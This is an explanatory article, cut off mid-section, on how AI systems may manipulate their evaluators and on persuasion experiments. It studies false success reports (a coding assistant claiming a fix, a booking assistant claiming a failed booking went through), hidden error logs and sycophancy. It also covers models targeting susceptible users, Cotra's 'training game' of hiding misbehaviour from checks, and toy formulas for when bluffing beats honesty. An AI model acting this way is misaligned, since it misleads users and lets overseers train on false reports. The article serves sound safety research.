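# How the Risk That AI Systems Manipulate Their Evaluators Changes with Persuasive Skill and Planning Horizon

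## What evaluator manipulation is

Evaluator manipulation means getting a better judgment by influencing the evaluator's beliefs, feelings or information instead of by doing the task better. In artificial intelligence, the evaluator is the person or model whose judgments developers use to train a system or to choose between versions of it. This can be a paid rater, a user of a product, or a second model that stands in for them. It is an open question whether manipulation becomes more likely, and harder to detect, as models become more persuasive, understand their evaluators better and work towards more distant rewards.

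Suppose a web shop charges some customers twice, and a programmer asks a coding assistant to stop it. The assistant edits three files but the double charge remains. It then confidently reports that it found the cause and fixed the bug, and that the tests pass. The programmer finds the report clear and gives it a thumbs-up. An honest report that the changes did not help would probably have earned a thumbs-down. If the developer trains the next version on these ratings, the training will favor the false report over an honest one. The programmer's mistake adds to the evaluator's false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as right.

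### From ratings to rewards

Developers turn to human judgment when they cannot write down exactly what they want. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), on joint work with the AI company DeepMind, describes training a simulated robot to do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two short clips and picked the one closer to a backflip. An algorithm then looked for the reward function (a rule that scores each behaviour) that best explained the picks, and reinforcement learning adjusted the robot so that high-scoring behaviour became more frequent. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 picks, which took the person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated practice.

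The same post describes an early case of evaluator manipulation. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved its hand between the object and the camera. The evaluators were judging from video, so it looked to them as if the robot was holding the object. The robot need not have understood cameras to do this. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let people judge depth.

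Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this loop to language models, training them to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. The method that became standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked several answers to the same request. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings. The language model then wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards higher scores. The contractors preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

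The contractors never see most of the answers rewarded in the last step, because a reward model that only approximates their judgment scores the answers instead. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the result over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. He thinks RLHF can reduce this problem but never fully solve it. In one of his examples, a model repeats rare tokens (fragments of text) because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores, which is a software defect that changes nobody's beliefs. In another, a model learns to write long, confident-sounding answers that help no more than short ones. This is much closer to evaluator manipulation, since the reward model presumably gives such answers high scores because the people whose ratings it was trained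 on did too.

Developers usually restrain over-optimization by subtracting a penalty from the reward, which grows as the model's outputs drift away from those of the model it started as:

reward = reward model's score − λ × distance from the starting model

Here λ sets how strict the penalty is. The penalty works well against gibberish, which the starting model would almost never have written. It probably works less well against the programmer's false report, because any coding assistant already writes "I found the cause and fixed it" many times a day.

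RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes two additions. Developers increasingly use rewards that a program can verify, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and these leave far less room for persuasion. They also let language models do some of the rating, which is cheaper than paying people, though the balance between human and AI ratings in the leading models is not public. An AI rater is still an evaluator in the sense used here, and an answer can mislead it too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that when the company chooses reward signals for ChatGPT, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

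### Paid raters and users

User approval and paid raters' preferences are different measures of an answer. Developers or contractors pay annotators to judge outputs, usually with instructions and a time limit. User feedback comes from people using the product and includes thumbs-up clicks, continued use, and return visits. Lambert adds less direct signals, such as asking for a new answer or closing the tab.

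Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give three reasons why companies want the second kind. It is free to collect, it tracks the satisfaction and engagement that companies earn money from, and it lets them fit a model to each person's tastes. The paper also lists ways it goes wrong. People reward answers that confirm their views, give feedback before they see an answer's consequences, and often cannot see what the system did. A few may reward harmful behaviour on purpose.

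Paid raters share some of these weaknesses, above all the inability to see everything, but they have less reason to want the user proved right. Someone who asks about a quarrel with a sister has a stake in the answer that a rater comparing two responses does not. User feedback is therefore more likely to encourage sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Lambert mentions a related question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, since separating the two jobs might reduce sycophancy. OpenAI reported that a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably contributed to a noticeably sycophantic update of ChatGPT in April 2025.

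Annotator feedback also has a weakness. The programmer with the web shop will hear from angry customers within the week and can stop using the assistant, but a paid rater who accepted the same report under a time limit would never find out about the problem. Users can therefore correct a mistaken judgment that annotators would leave in place, but this helps training only if the correction reaches the training data, since an earlier thumbs-up doesn't change by itself.

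### Persuasion, manipulation, deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines three nested terms. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour, and it is rational when it offers facts and reasons the person can examine. Manipulation is a harmful subset of persuasion that bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that works by causing a false belief.

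An assistant that fixes a bug and attaches the test log persuades the programmer rationally. An assistant that reports a fix it has not made deceives the programmer. A third assistant admits partial failure but surrounds the admission with praise for the programmer's elegant architecture, so that the programmer approves the work because of a good mood. If the praise is accurate, this is manipulation without a false statement.

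Some definitions of manipulation require the influence to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on an interface that exposes manipulative tactics to users, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but gives guilt trips as a counterexample, since they often work in the open. A definition that doesn't require covertness suits evaluator manipulation better, because a chatbot that openly pleads for five stars is still trying to raise its rating by means other than the quality of its work.

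Intent is harder to define. Akbulut and colleagues describe both manipulation and deception as deliberate, which fits experiments where a researcher gives a model a covert goal but would exclude much of the manipulation that training can produce. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* sets out a test that requires no claims about machine minds: a system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Under this test, manipulation without such a process is incidental. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists intent as one axis alongside incentives, covertness and harm, so a system can have a strong incentive to manipulate without planning to do so.

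Williams and colleagues produced a case very like that one. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, act as a booking assistant for users simulated by another language model. The booking tool returned an error. The simulated users could not see the tool, and they tended to give bad feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. The researchers then trained the model on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to talk users out of the trip (for example, by questioning whether the weather in New York was suitable), or to carry on as if it had never called the tool.

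Nothing in that procedure requires the model to plan. Its answers vary at random, so now and then one claims success. That answer gets a thumbs-up, and training makes answers like it more common. Williams and colleagues name imperfect feedback as the root cause and expect other training methods to give the same result. When they let their trained models reason in a hidden scratchpad, some passages were consistent with strategy, but the most striking feature was reasoning distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded. They chose situations where they expected trouble, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real products, but it does show that selection alone can produce manipulation. The theoretical paper *When Your AIs Deceive You* similarly concludes that training a system to produce what looks good to a person, rather than what is good, can lead to "deceptive inflation",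 where performance looks better than it is.

Intent still matters because it can affect how easily later checks detect manipulation. A habit learned in training, with no plan behind it, will probably appear in much the same form wherever someone looks for it, while a system that reasons about its evaluator could behave differently when it expects a check.

### Skill, knowledge of the evaluator, and two kinds of horizon

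Worries about the future rest on the growth of three quantities. The most obvious is persuasive skill, the ability to change what people believe or do. It affects both the success of an attempt and the incentive to make one, because, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out, a system whose outputs barely influence people has little to gain from influencing them.

Another factor is how well a model understands its evaluator, including who is judging, by what standard, and what that judge can check. Williams and colleagues observed a crude form of this understanding when they made only 2 percent of their simulated users susceptible to manipulation. In therapy-like conversations, the trained model identified those users from hints in their background and behaved properly with the others. Three terms describe more elaborate forms. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to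 tell that it is being tested. Metagaming is reasoning about how graders or overseers will treat it, outside the terms of the task. Reward-seeking is choosing actions because the model believes the grader will reward them, even when the developer or user wants something else.

Horizon, the remaining quantity, has two meanings. Task horizon is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Optimization horizon is how long after an action a reward can come and still be credited to that action in training. An agent might complete a task that would take a programmer two days, and so have a long task horizon, while its training rewards only the verdict on the final report.

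Task horizon and optimization horizon affect manipulation in different ways. With a longer task horizon, the evaluator sees less of the work and depends more on the system's own summary of it. The effect of a longer optimization horizon is less clear. The lie about the booking earns a high reward because the user gives the thumbs-up before reaching the airport, and a reward that also counted the user's opinion a week later would penalize it. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2024 that current reinforcement learning maximized only short-term outcomes. OpenAI similarly said that its own mistake was an update that focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). But a longer optimization horizon also rewards slower strategies. In another of the Williams experiments, users asked whether to try something harmful, and the simulation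 gave those who went ahead a pleasant experience, which raised their later ratings in the same conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, and its horizon extended only one exchange ahead.

### Four factors

The danger from evaluator manipulation depends on whether it benefits the model, whether the model can do it, whether the model tries, and whether anyone notices. "Tries" refers here to propensity, which is how often a model's outputs contain an attempt, and doesn't imply an inner wish. Efficacy is how often the attempts work. Akbulut and colleagues measured the two separately and found that frequent use of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success.

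Separating the factors also shows which one each remedy affects. Automated checks reduce what a system can gain from a false report, and losing customers may do the same. Scalable oversight, meaning methods such as AI critiques and debate that help weaker evaluators judge stronger systems, makes manipulation attempts more likely to fail and easier to notice. An audit or an angry customer can also expose an attempt later, after the evaluator has given the high rating.

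One factor in the risk can therefore increase with capability while another does not. As an invented example, suppose a coding assistant fails at 10,000 tasks. It writes misleading reports on 5 percent of them, 60 percent of those reports convince the user, and the developer later catches a third of the convincing ones. That leaves 200 false reports in the training data as examples of good work. Suppose a more persuasive successor fails as often but writes misleading reports on only 1 percent of its failures, and 90 percent of them convince the user. At the same detection rate, 60 remain. If it still wrote them on 5 percent of its failures, 300 would remain.

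## Theoretical arguments that the risk grows

A more persuasive model may attempt manipulation less often, so any argument that the risk grows has to include a reason to expect that attempts will stay common or that the remaining ones will be harder to catch. Researchers proposed most of these reasons before language models could do long tasks on their own, so their arguments rest on general claims about search, feedback and planning.

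### Search and measurable goals

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, put the argument in a general form in *What failure looks like* (2019). Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, or build a predictive model of Bob and search it for actions that end in a vote for Alice. Now suppose they want to help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote. Trial and error doesn't help much here, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. The argument runs:

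1. Trial and error works well on goals that people can measure over short periods, and badly on others.
2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies.
3. People will use this power on measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as reported life satisfaction.
4. Strong enough search finds ways to raise the stand-in alone, and manipulating whoever takes the measurement is often one of them.

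It follows that manipulation improves along with search, while the human reasoning that should catch it improves slowly if at all.

Christiano expects people to notice the early failures and fix the measurable proxies behind them. He thinks this will stop working once the system is too complex for people to fix by reasoning about it, and they rely instead on trial and error, which has a measurable target of its own. In his story, investors end up with advisers who manipulate them into believing that their money has done some good. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says the danger is most likely in a world where very few people understand the most important domains.

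The robot hand that moved between the object and the camera is a small example of the fourth premise. The claim that repair breaks down is more doubtful, because the argument doesn't establish how fast repair improves. Machine learning systems also write tests, check proofs and find faults in other models' work. A programmer with a good test suite can test whether customers still pay twice, and a well-written report won't change the result. The argument is most convincing for work whose quality becomes clear late or never, such as strategic advice, and least convincing for code and mathematics.

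### What the evaluator cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Leon Lang and colleagues, proves a theorem about a related worry. It assumes a competent evaluator who sees only part of each run of work, such as a log file. Each run has a true value, G. From the visible part, the evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the run by its expected value under that belief, called G_obs. Standard RLHF treats the ratings as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it trains the system to maximize G_obs.

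A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Averaging G over all the runs a policy produces gives its true performance, and averaging G_obs gives its apparent performance. The two differ in a simple way:

apparent performance − true performance = average overestimate − average underestimate

A run's overestimate is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimate is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Either is zero when the difference goes the other way. The paper defines two failures, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

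- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimate is larger than under the best policy, and apparent performance is higher.
- **Overjustification:** the average underestimate is smaller than under the best policy, and true performance is lower. The system gives up real value in order to look better.

Suppose that training finds the policy with the highest apparent performance, that this policy is not truly the best, and that the truly best policy does not look the best. The trained policy then has higher apparent performance and lower true performance than the best policy, so apparent performance minus true performance is larger for the trained policy. By the equation, either its overestimate is larger than the best policy's, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimate is smaller, which is overjustification. The theorem also requires that the same events always produce the same observations.

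The paper's main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a programming toolkit for graphics chips. The agent can skip CUDA, try to install it with error messages showing, or try with the messages suppressed. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator cannot tell a skipped installation from a hidden failure. In one test, the installation worked half the time and the evaluator put the chance that an empty log hid a failure at 50 percent. With RLHF, the agent learned to suppress errors, a case of deceptive inflation. In another test, the installation worked one time in ten and the evaluator put that chance at 90 percent. The agent's behavior changed to overjustification: it tried to install CUDA with error messages showing, although skipping it would have been better, because the more suspicious evaluator would probably have taken an empty log for a hidden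 failure.

The theorem contains no term for capability. It describes the end point of training with unlimited comparisons and a single evaluator whose beliefs never change. Any argument that the risk grows must therefore add an assumption, either that stronger optimization gets closer to that end point or that the evaluator sees less of longer tasks. Lang and colleagues expect evaluators to see less as assistants do more of their work in the background.

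The setup also leaves out what evaluators learn about the system. If the evaluator knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true performance would be equal. The paper calls this case unrealistic, but partial knowledge is common. Someone who has used an assistant for a year, for example, discounts its cheerful reports. A paid rater who sees one answer from an unnamed model lacks that experience.

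Telling the training algorithm about the evaluator's blind spots helps, but not always. In four small tests where the standard method had failed, the corrected method found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's preference between the two could not affect the ratings.

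### Correction and hiding

Nobody has to plan anything in Lang's theorem. Planning enters with Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), she imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on human feedback across many kinds of task until it can automate scientific research. Magma races ahead and takes only basic safety measures. Cotra adopted these two assumptions to see what would happen without further precautions, and did not claim that they were true. Her argument has three main premises:

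1. Evaluators make systematic mistakes, so in some situations a misleading answer earns more reward than an honest one.
2. A model that can do frontier research will understand that it is in training, and will understand the psychology of the people who rate it.
3. Training favors whichever strategy earns the most reward across all situations.

She concludes that Alex would learn to "play the training game", which means looking as good as possible to its evaluators and disregarding their intentions when these conflict with reward. In one of her examples, the Catholic Church trains a model in the 1400s. If the model discovered that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would get more reward by concealing this. Replacing ordinary raters with the best scholars of the age would not help, since they also believed that the Sun goes around the Earth.

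Cotra makes a similar point about every basic safety measure she considers. If Magma hired wiser raters to judge how Alex treats less informed people, Alex could act as if the wisest available raters were always watching and exploit the mistakes they still make. Magma could also plant opportunities to cheat and punish Alex for taking them. Cotra grants that this would deter some real cheating, because Alex could not always tell a trap from a real opportunity. But a model that knew things its trainers did not could recognize some opportunities as ones they could not have staged.

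Most importantly, Cotra expects that if Magma catches Alex misbehaving and penalizes it, detectable misbehavior will fall dramatically, but Alex will learn to avoid only what people might later discover. In the *Appendices* that the blog Cold Takes published with the essay, Alex comes to maximize the reward that remains on record after all later revisions. Christiano had similarly argued in 2019 that giving more influence to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best way to get influence.

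The claim has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, penalties reduce manipulation overall but raise the share that the developer's checks miss. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model produces 100 manipulative answers in every 10,000, and the checks can catch 80 of them. If penalties remove 95 percent of those 80, 4 remain, along with the 20 that the checks cannot catch. The total has fallen from 100 to 24, but the share that the checks miss has risen from 20 percent to 83 percent. A developer who counts only caught cases sees a 95 percent improvement, when the real one is 76 percent. This effect does not require the model to plan.

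In the strong version, the 20 grows because a model that can no longer manipulate in the old ways finds ways that the checks miss. This requires that one tendency produce both kinds of answer and that the model understand the checks well enough to get around them. But penalties for obvious manipulation could instead teach the model to avoid misleading people in general, which would shrink the 20 as well. Cotra admits that test results will not easily show which has happened, since a model that has learned honesty and a model that has learned to anticipate tests would both pass more tests over time.

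Her third premise is that even a few exploitable situations make the training game the better strategy, because honesty can at best tie with it. This is true of a perfect optimizer, but the premise deserves more doubt than it usually gets. If one task in 10,000 offers an extra 0.5 of reward for deception, looking out for such tasks gains an average of only 0.00005 per task. It also has drawbacks, such as longer reasoning or an occasional misjudged attempt, so training might easily never pick up an advantage that small. The argument is stronger when exploitable tasks are more common, which depends mainly on how good the evaluators are.

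### Planning for reward

Cotra's argument assumes that training pushes a model towards reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts from an idealized agent that already plans for its goal but must learn from experience what that goal is.

Cohen and colleagues' reasoning can be applied to the coding assistant from the web shop, which receives a reward of 1 whenever the programmer clicks thumbs-up. One hypothesis is that the reward stands for a fixed bug, and another is that it stands for the click. Both predict the same rewards as long as the programmer judges correctly. When the programmer mistakenly approves a false report, the reward still arrives, which fits the click hypothesis and counts against the bug hypothesis. No experience can favor the bug hypothesis over the click hypothesis, because a reward never arrives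 without the click. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent has an incentive to intervene in how the reward is provided, and manipulating the person who provides it is one way to do that.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions, including, according to Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any winnable game. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with human survival. Their paper also discusses possible remedies, including myopia (training an agent to care only about immediate reward), imitation of people and risk aversion, and their concerns about each.

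The argument is hard to fault as an account of what an ideal planner would infer. Critics have focused instead on whether current training produces anything like that planner.

### When a bluff pays

A small model, invented here for illustration, shows how skill and penalties interact. An AI system cannot solve a task. If it admits this, it earns partial credit, a. If it bluffs, it earns 1 when the evaluator believes it and loses k when the evaluator catches it, which happens with probability d. The average reward for bluffing is (1 − d) − kd, so bluffing pays when

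1 − d − kd > a, which is the same as d < (1 − a) / (1 + k)

The table gives the threshold for d. Below it, bluffing earns more than admitting failure.

| Credit for admitting failure (a) | No penalty (k = 0) | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Suppose a system gets a reward of 1 for an undetected bluff, a reward of a for admitting failure, and a penalty of k for a bluff that is caught, and the evaluator catches a fraction d of bluffs. With a = 0.3 and k = 1, admitting failure is the better choice if the evaluator catches more than 35 percent of bluffs. With k = 4, catching more than 14 percent is enough. Persuasive skill lowers d. If a new model's bluffs cut the detection rate from 0.4 to 0.2, bluffing becomes the better choice at k = 1 but not at k = 4. Better checking tools raise d again, so the risk depends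 on the system's persuasive skill relative to the evaluator's ability to catch bluffs. Some researchers model oversight similarly, giving both sides Elo ratings, as in chess.

A developer could raise the penalty whenever d falls, but evaluators sometimes reject honest work too. At d = 0.05, the penalty must exceed 13 to deter bluffing. If evaluators also wrongly reject 2 percent of true reports of success, a penalty of 13 cuts the average reward for a true report from 1 to 0.72. The gain from solving the task instead of admitting failure then falls from 0.7 to 0.42. Raising the credit for an honest admission, a, to 0.6 makes bluffing less attractive, but the system then gains only 0.4 from solving the task and may learn to give up on hard tasks.

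The formula compares only average earnings, so it applies whether or not the system weighs its chances.

Knowing the evaluator matters because d is an average. Suppose half of the raters catch 70 percent of bluffs and the other half catch 10 percent. The average is 0.4, so with a = 0.3 and k = 1, a system that bluffs to everyone does worse than an honest one. A system that recognizes the lenient raters and bluffs only to them earns 0.8 per bluff. The model that Williams and colleagues trained learned a similar distinction, singling out susceptible users. A developer who measured only the average detection rate would conclude that the checks were strict enough.

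### Influence as an investment

The bluff pays at once or not at all. A longer optimization horizon adds a different incentive, which another invented model describes. Suppose influencing the evaluator costs c now. An agent might spend part of a task winning the trust of its reviewer, for example, and get a lower rating for that task. In return, every later rating rises by g. Training discounts each later rating by a factor γ per step, so a reward two steps away counts γ² as much as an immediate one. After n later ratings, the investment has paid for itself if

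g × (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ) > c

With c = 0.20, the number of later ratings needed is:

| Gain per later rating (g) | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7 | 13 | never |
| 0.06 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

At γ = 0.8 and g = 0.03, all later gains together add up to no more than 0.12, so even an endless series of ratings doesn't make up for c. Influencing the evaluator can be worthwhile for the agent only if γ is greater than c / (c + g), which is about 0.87 for the smaller gain and 0.77 for the larger. A more persuasive agent gets a larger g from the same effort, so greater skill can make influence worthwhile at a horizon where it previously wasn't, with no change to the training method.

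Replacing evaluators works like lowering γ. If a new evaluator has a 20 percent chance of permanently taking over before each rating, then γ = 1 has the same effect as γ = 0.8, and an agent with g = 0.03 never gains back what it gave up to manipulate the evaluator. This protection fails when the influence outlasts the evaluator, for instance when one reviewer's favorable notes go into a file that the next reviewer reads.

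### Does training have to find manipulation by chance?

Reinforcement can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. If a trick appears in one answer in a million, a training run with 100,000 rated answers has about a 10 percent chance of ever producing it. In the other 90 percent of runs, the trick never appears, so its high reward has no effect. This is a good objection to scenarios in which a model spontaneously adopts an elaborate plan, but a poor one to the false bug report, which coding assistants produce without any special training.

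Christiano raised a version of this reply himself. Training modifies policies that already work, so a model may be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to earn a good score. But he added that once a model reaches that level, if it still understands its goal imperfectly, a little more influence-seeking may improve its score as much as a better understanding would.

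The reply is weaker still for a model that reasons before it answers. Such a model can consider what its grader will check, find a way around the check, and collect the reward in one attempt, where random variation might have needed a million. The *Appendices* to Cotra's essay add that the update after such an attempt strengthens whatever led to it. A later penalty may not fully undo this.

Cotra also responds to the view that a model caught cheating while it is still weak will acquire a lasting aversion to cheating, as children who learn not to steal grow into adults who mostly don't. She objects that the comparison with a child is misleading because a model has read a great deal about machine learning before its first reward. Other early habits, such as curiosity, could also earn just as much reward without creating an aversion to cheating. Her response shows that the aversion is not guaranteed,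 but not that it is unlikely, and developers can train for it deliberately. However, earlier safety training did not protect the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues studied.

### Reward as a signal and as a goal

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a model need not pursue reward, or even represent it. In common reinforcement learning algorithms, reward is a number that determines how strongly an update reinforces the computations behind an action. A model that earned rewards by fixing bugs may come to pursue fixed bugs, tidy code, or something we have no name for. It has no particular reason to start tampering with its reward unless it has already gained from doing so during training.

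This reply most weakens the argument of Cohen and colleagues, whose agent plans to obtain reward. It also weakens Cotra's scenario, in which Alex works out how each evaluator will score it. It doesn't affect Lang's theorem, which concerns the policy that training arrives at, whatever that policy values. Nor does it affect the bluffing model, because a false report that earns more reward than an honest one becomes more common whether or not the system cares about the score. Evaluator manipulation can therefore grow without reward-seeking, although the most alarming versions need something like it.

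Cotra also considers a model whose motives are only indirectly related to its training objective, much as humans, whom evolution selected for reproduction, came to want companionship, money and prestige. She thinks such a model would still have a reason to score well during training, because a high score makes future models more likely to share its aims. That reason applies only to a model with aims beyond the current task. A model with a strong drive to finish each task but no longer-term aims would mislead its evaluator only where doing so helped finish the task or where training had made it a habit.

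Some designs try to remove the incentive directly. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes one called current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function). The agent judges possible futures by its current reward function, so a future in which someone has made the function more generous scores no higher for it. This deals with tampering with the reward function, but not by itself with false information fed into an unchanged one, as when the web shop's coding assistant reports a fix it never made.

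### Grading one step at a time

If training credits each action only with its own immediate grade, γ is in effect zero and the system gains nothing by investing in later ratings. This reply is correct, and experiments that vary the horizon can test it, but it doesn't apply to the bluff, which earns its reward immediately.

Grading steps before their results are known may make bluffing easier in one respect. An evaluator who grades an early step in a two-day programming task has to predict whether it will help. A persuasive explanation can influence that prediction more easily than it can influence the evaluator's judgment of a finished program that fails its tests. Waiting for the results gives the evaluator better information but lengthens the planning horizon again, so the developer has to accept more of one risk to reduce the other.

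Single-step training also doesn't stop developers from selecting over longer periods. Suppose a company trains several versions of a chatbot on individual answers and releases whichever one brings the most users back after a month. If one version makes people dependent on it, that version has an advantage in the comparison, even though training never rewarded an answer for its later effects. This selection is much weaker than training, because a company compares perhaps a handful of versions, while training adjusts a model a very large number of times. Still, repeated over several years of releases, it could also lead to chatbots that make people dependent on them.

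### More skill, fewer attempts

None of these arguments implies that attempts at manipulation must become more frequent as models improve. A more capable system solves more of its tasks, so it has fewer failures to cover up. Developers can also penalize manipulation, reward honest admissions and train for honesty directly.

Skill alone can do little in the invented example at the end of the previous section, where 500 attempts in 10,000 failed tasks left 200 false reports in the training data. A system that convinced every user and escaped every later check would leave one false report per attempt, so it would leave fewer than 200 if it made attempts on fewer than 2 percent of failed tasks. Greater skill can multiply the number of false reports per attempt by at most 2.5 in this example, while the attempt rate can fall by any factor.

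The total risk could still rise for two reasons. People give better systems harder tasks, so the number of failures may not shrink, and a false report about two weeks of work can hide more than one about a single bug. The attempt rate also has to include attempts that evaluators miss. If developers estimate it only from the attempts evaluators notice, a system that only became more convincing would appear to have become more honest.

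## Experiments on how persuasive models are

In the bluffing model, persuasive skill matters because it makes the evaluator less likely to catch a false report. The large experiments on persuasion measure a related but different ability, which is how far a model can move people's opinions, mostly about politics. Participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot that argues for one side, and then rate it again. The effect is the difference, in percentage points, between their average final rating and a control group's. An effect of 10 points would move someone from 45, mildly against a policy, to 55, mildly in favor.

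### Size helps less than training

Early experiments gave little cause for alarm. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a review for the research group Forethought, reports that Anthropic's 2024 study found its Claude 3 models roughly as persuasive as people, and that a 2025 analysis pooling seven studies found no significant difference between models and people. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors tested 24 language models on 25,982 people and found sharply diminishing returns to model size. If these results held in general, persuasive skill would soon level off, and the argument that risk grows with skill would be much weaker.

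The 2024 scaling result came from single written messages, but a model is more persuasive when it can reply. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more.

That comparison was a small part of three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which side to argue and gave it one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or presenting evidence. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across all models, the effect rose by 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training, which gives a simple formula:

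effect ≈ 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(computing power ÷ that of the largest models in 2025)

A model trained with a hundred times more computing power would therefore move opinions by about 13.8 points. Returns to size still diminish in this formula, because each further gain of 1.59 points requires ten times as much computing power as the last. Among models that companies had further trained using their own methods, the researchers found no reliable relation between size and persuasion.

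Other changes mattered more. The table gives the gain from each and the effect before the change, both in points.

| Change | Effect before | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Picking replies with a persuasion reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same, companies' own leading models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
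| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Tailoring to the individual | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers estimated that post-training (everything done to a model after its initial training) made models as much as 51 percent more persuasive, and prompting as much as 27 percent.

The third row is the most relevant to evaluator manipulation because its method resembles RLHF, but selects for changing people's beliefs instead of getting high ratings. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift the participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

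The gain was much smaller for the companies' leading models. The researchers suggest that those models give more uniform replies, so the reward model has less to choose from. If so, picking among replies may add little to a strong model. Full reinforcement learning could have a larger effect because it changes the model itself.

Persuasive skill therefore depends on whether developers train for it, or for something correlated with it, and not only on a model's size. It is an open question whether training for approval also makes models more persuasive. The later GPT-4o gained 3.5 points without getting bigger, but OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its post-training for outsiders to tell whether user or annotator ratings contributed.

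### More claims, fewer of them true

Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but they also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of claims were accurate. When the researchers told the later GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts. The accurate share of that version's claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. For a chatbot that combined the most persuasive settings, the researchers estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

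When the researchers told the large model Llama-3.1-405B to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. They look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly.

This is not very reassuring for training on human judgment. If raters reward answers with more supporting facts, and models that supply more facts get more of them wrong, then training will favor false claims even if no rater prefers a claim because it is false.

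### Models against expert persuaders

Matching ordinary people is weak evidence that models can outdo skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after a text conversation with either a model or a human persuader, without being told which. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

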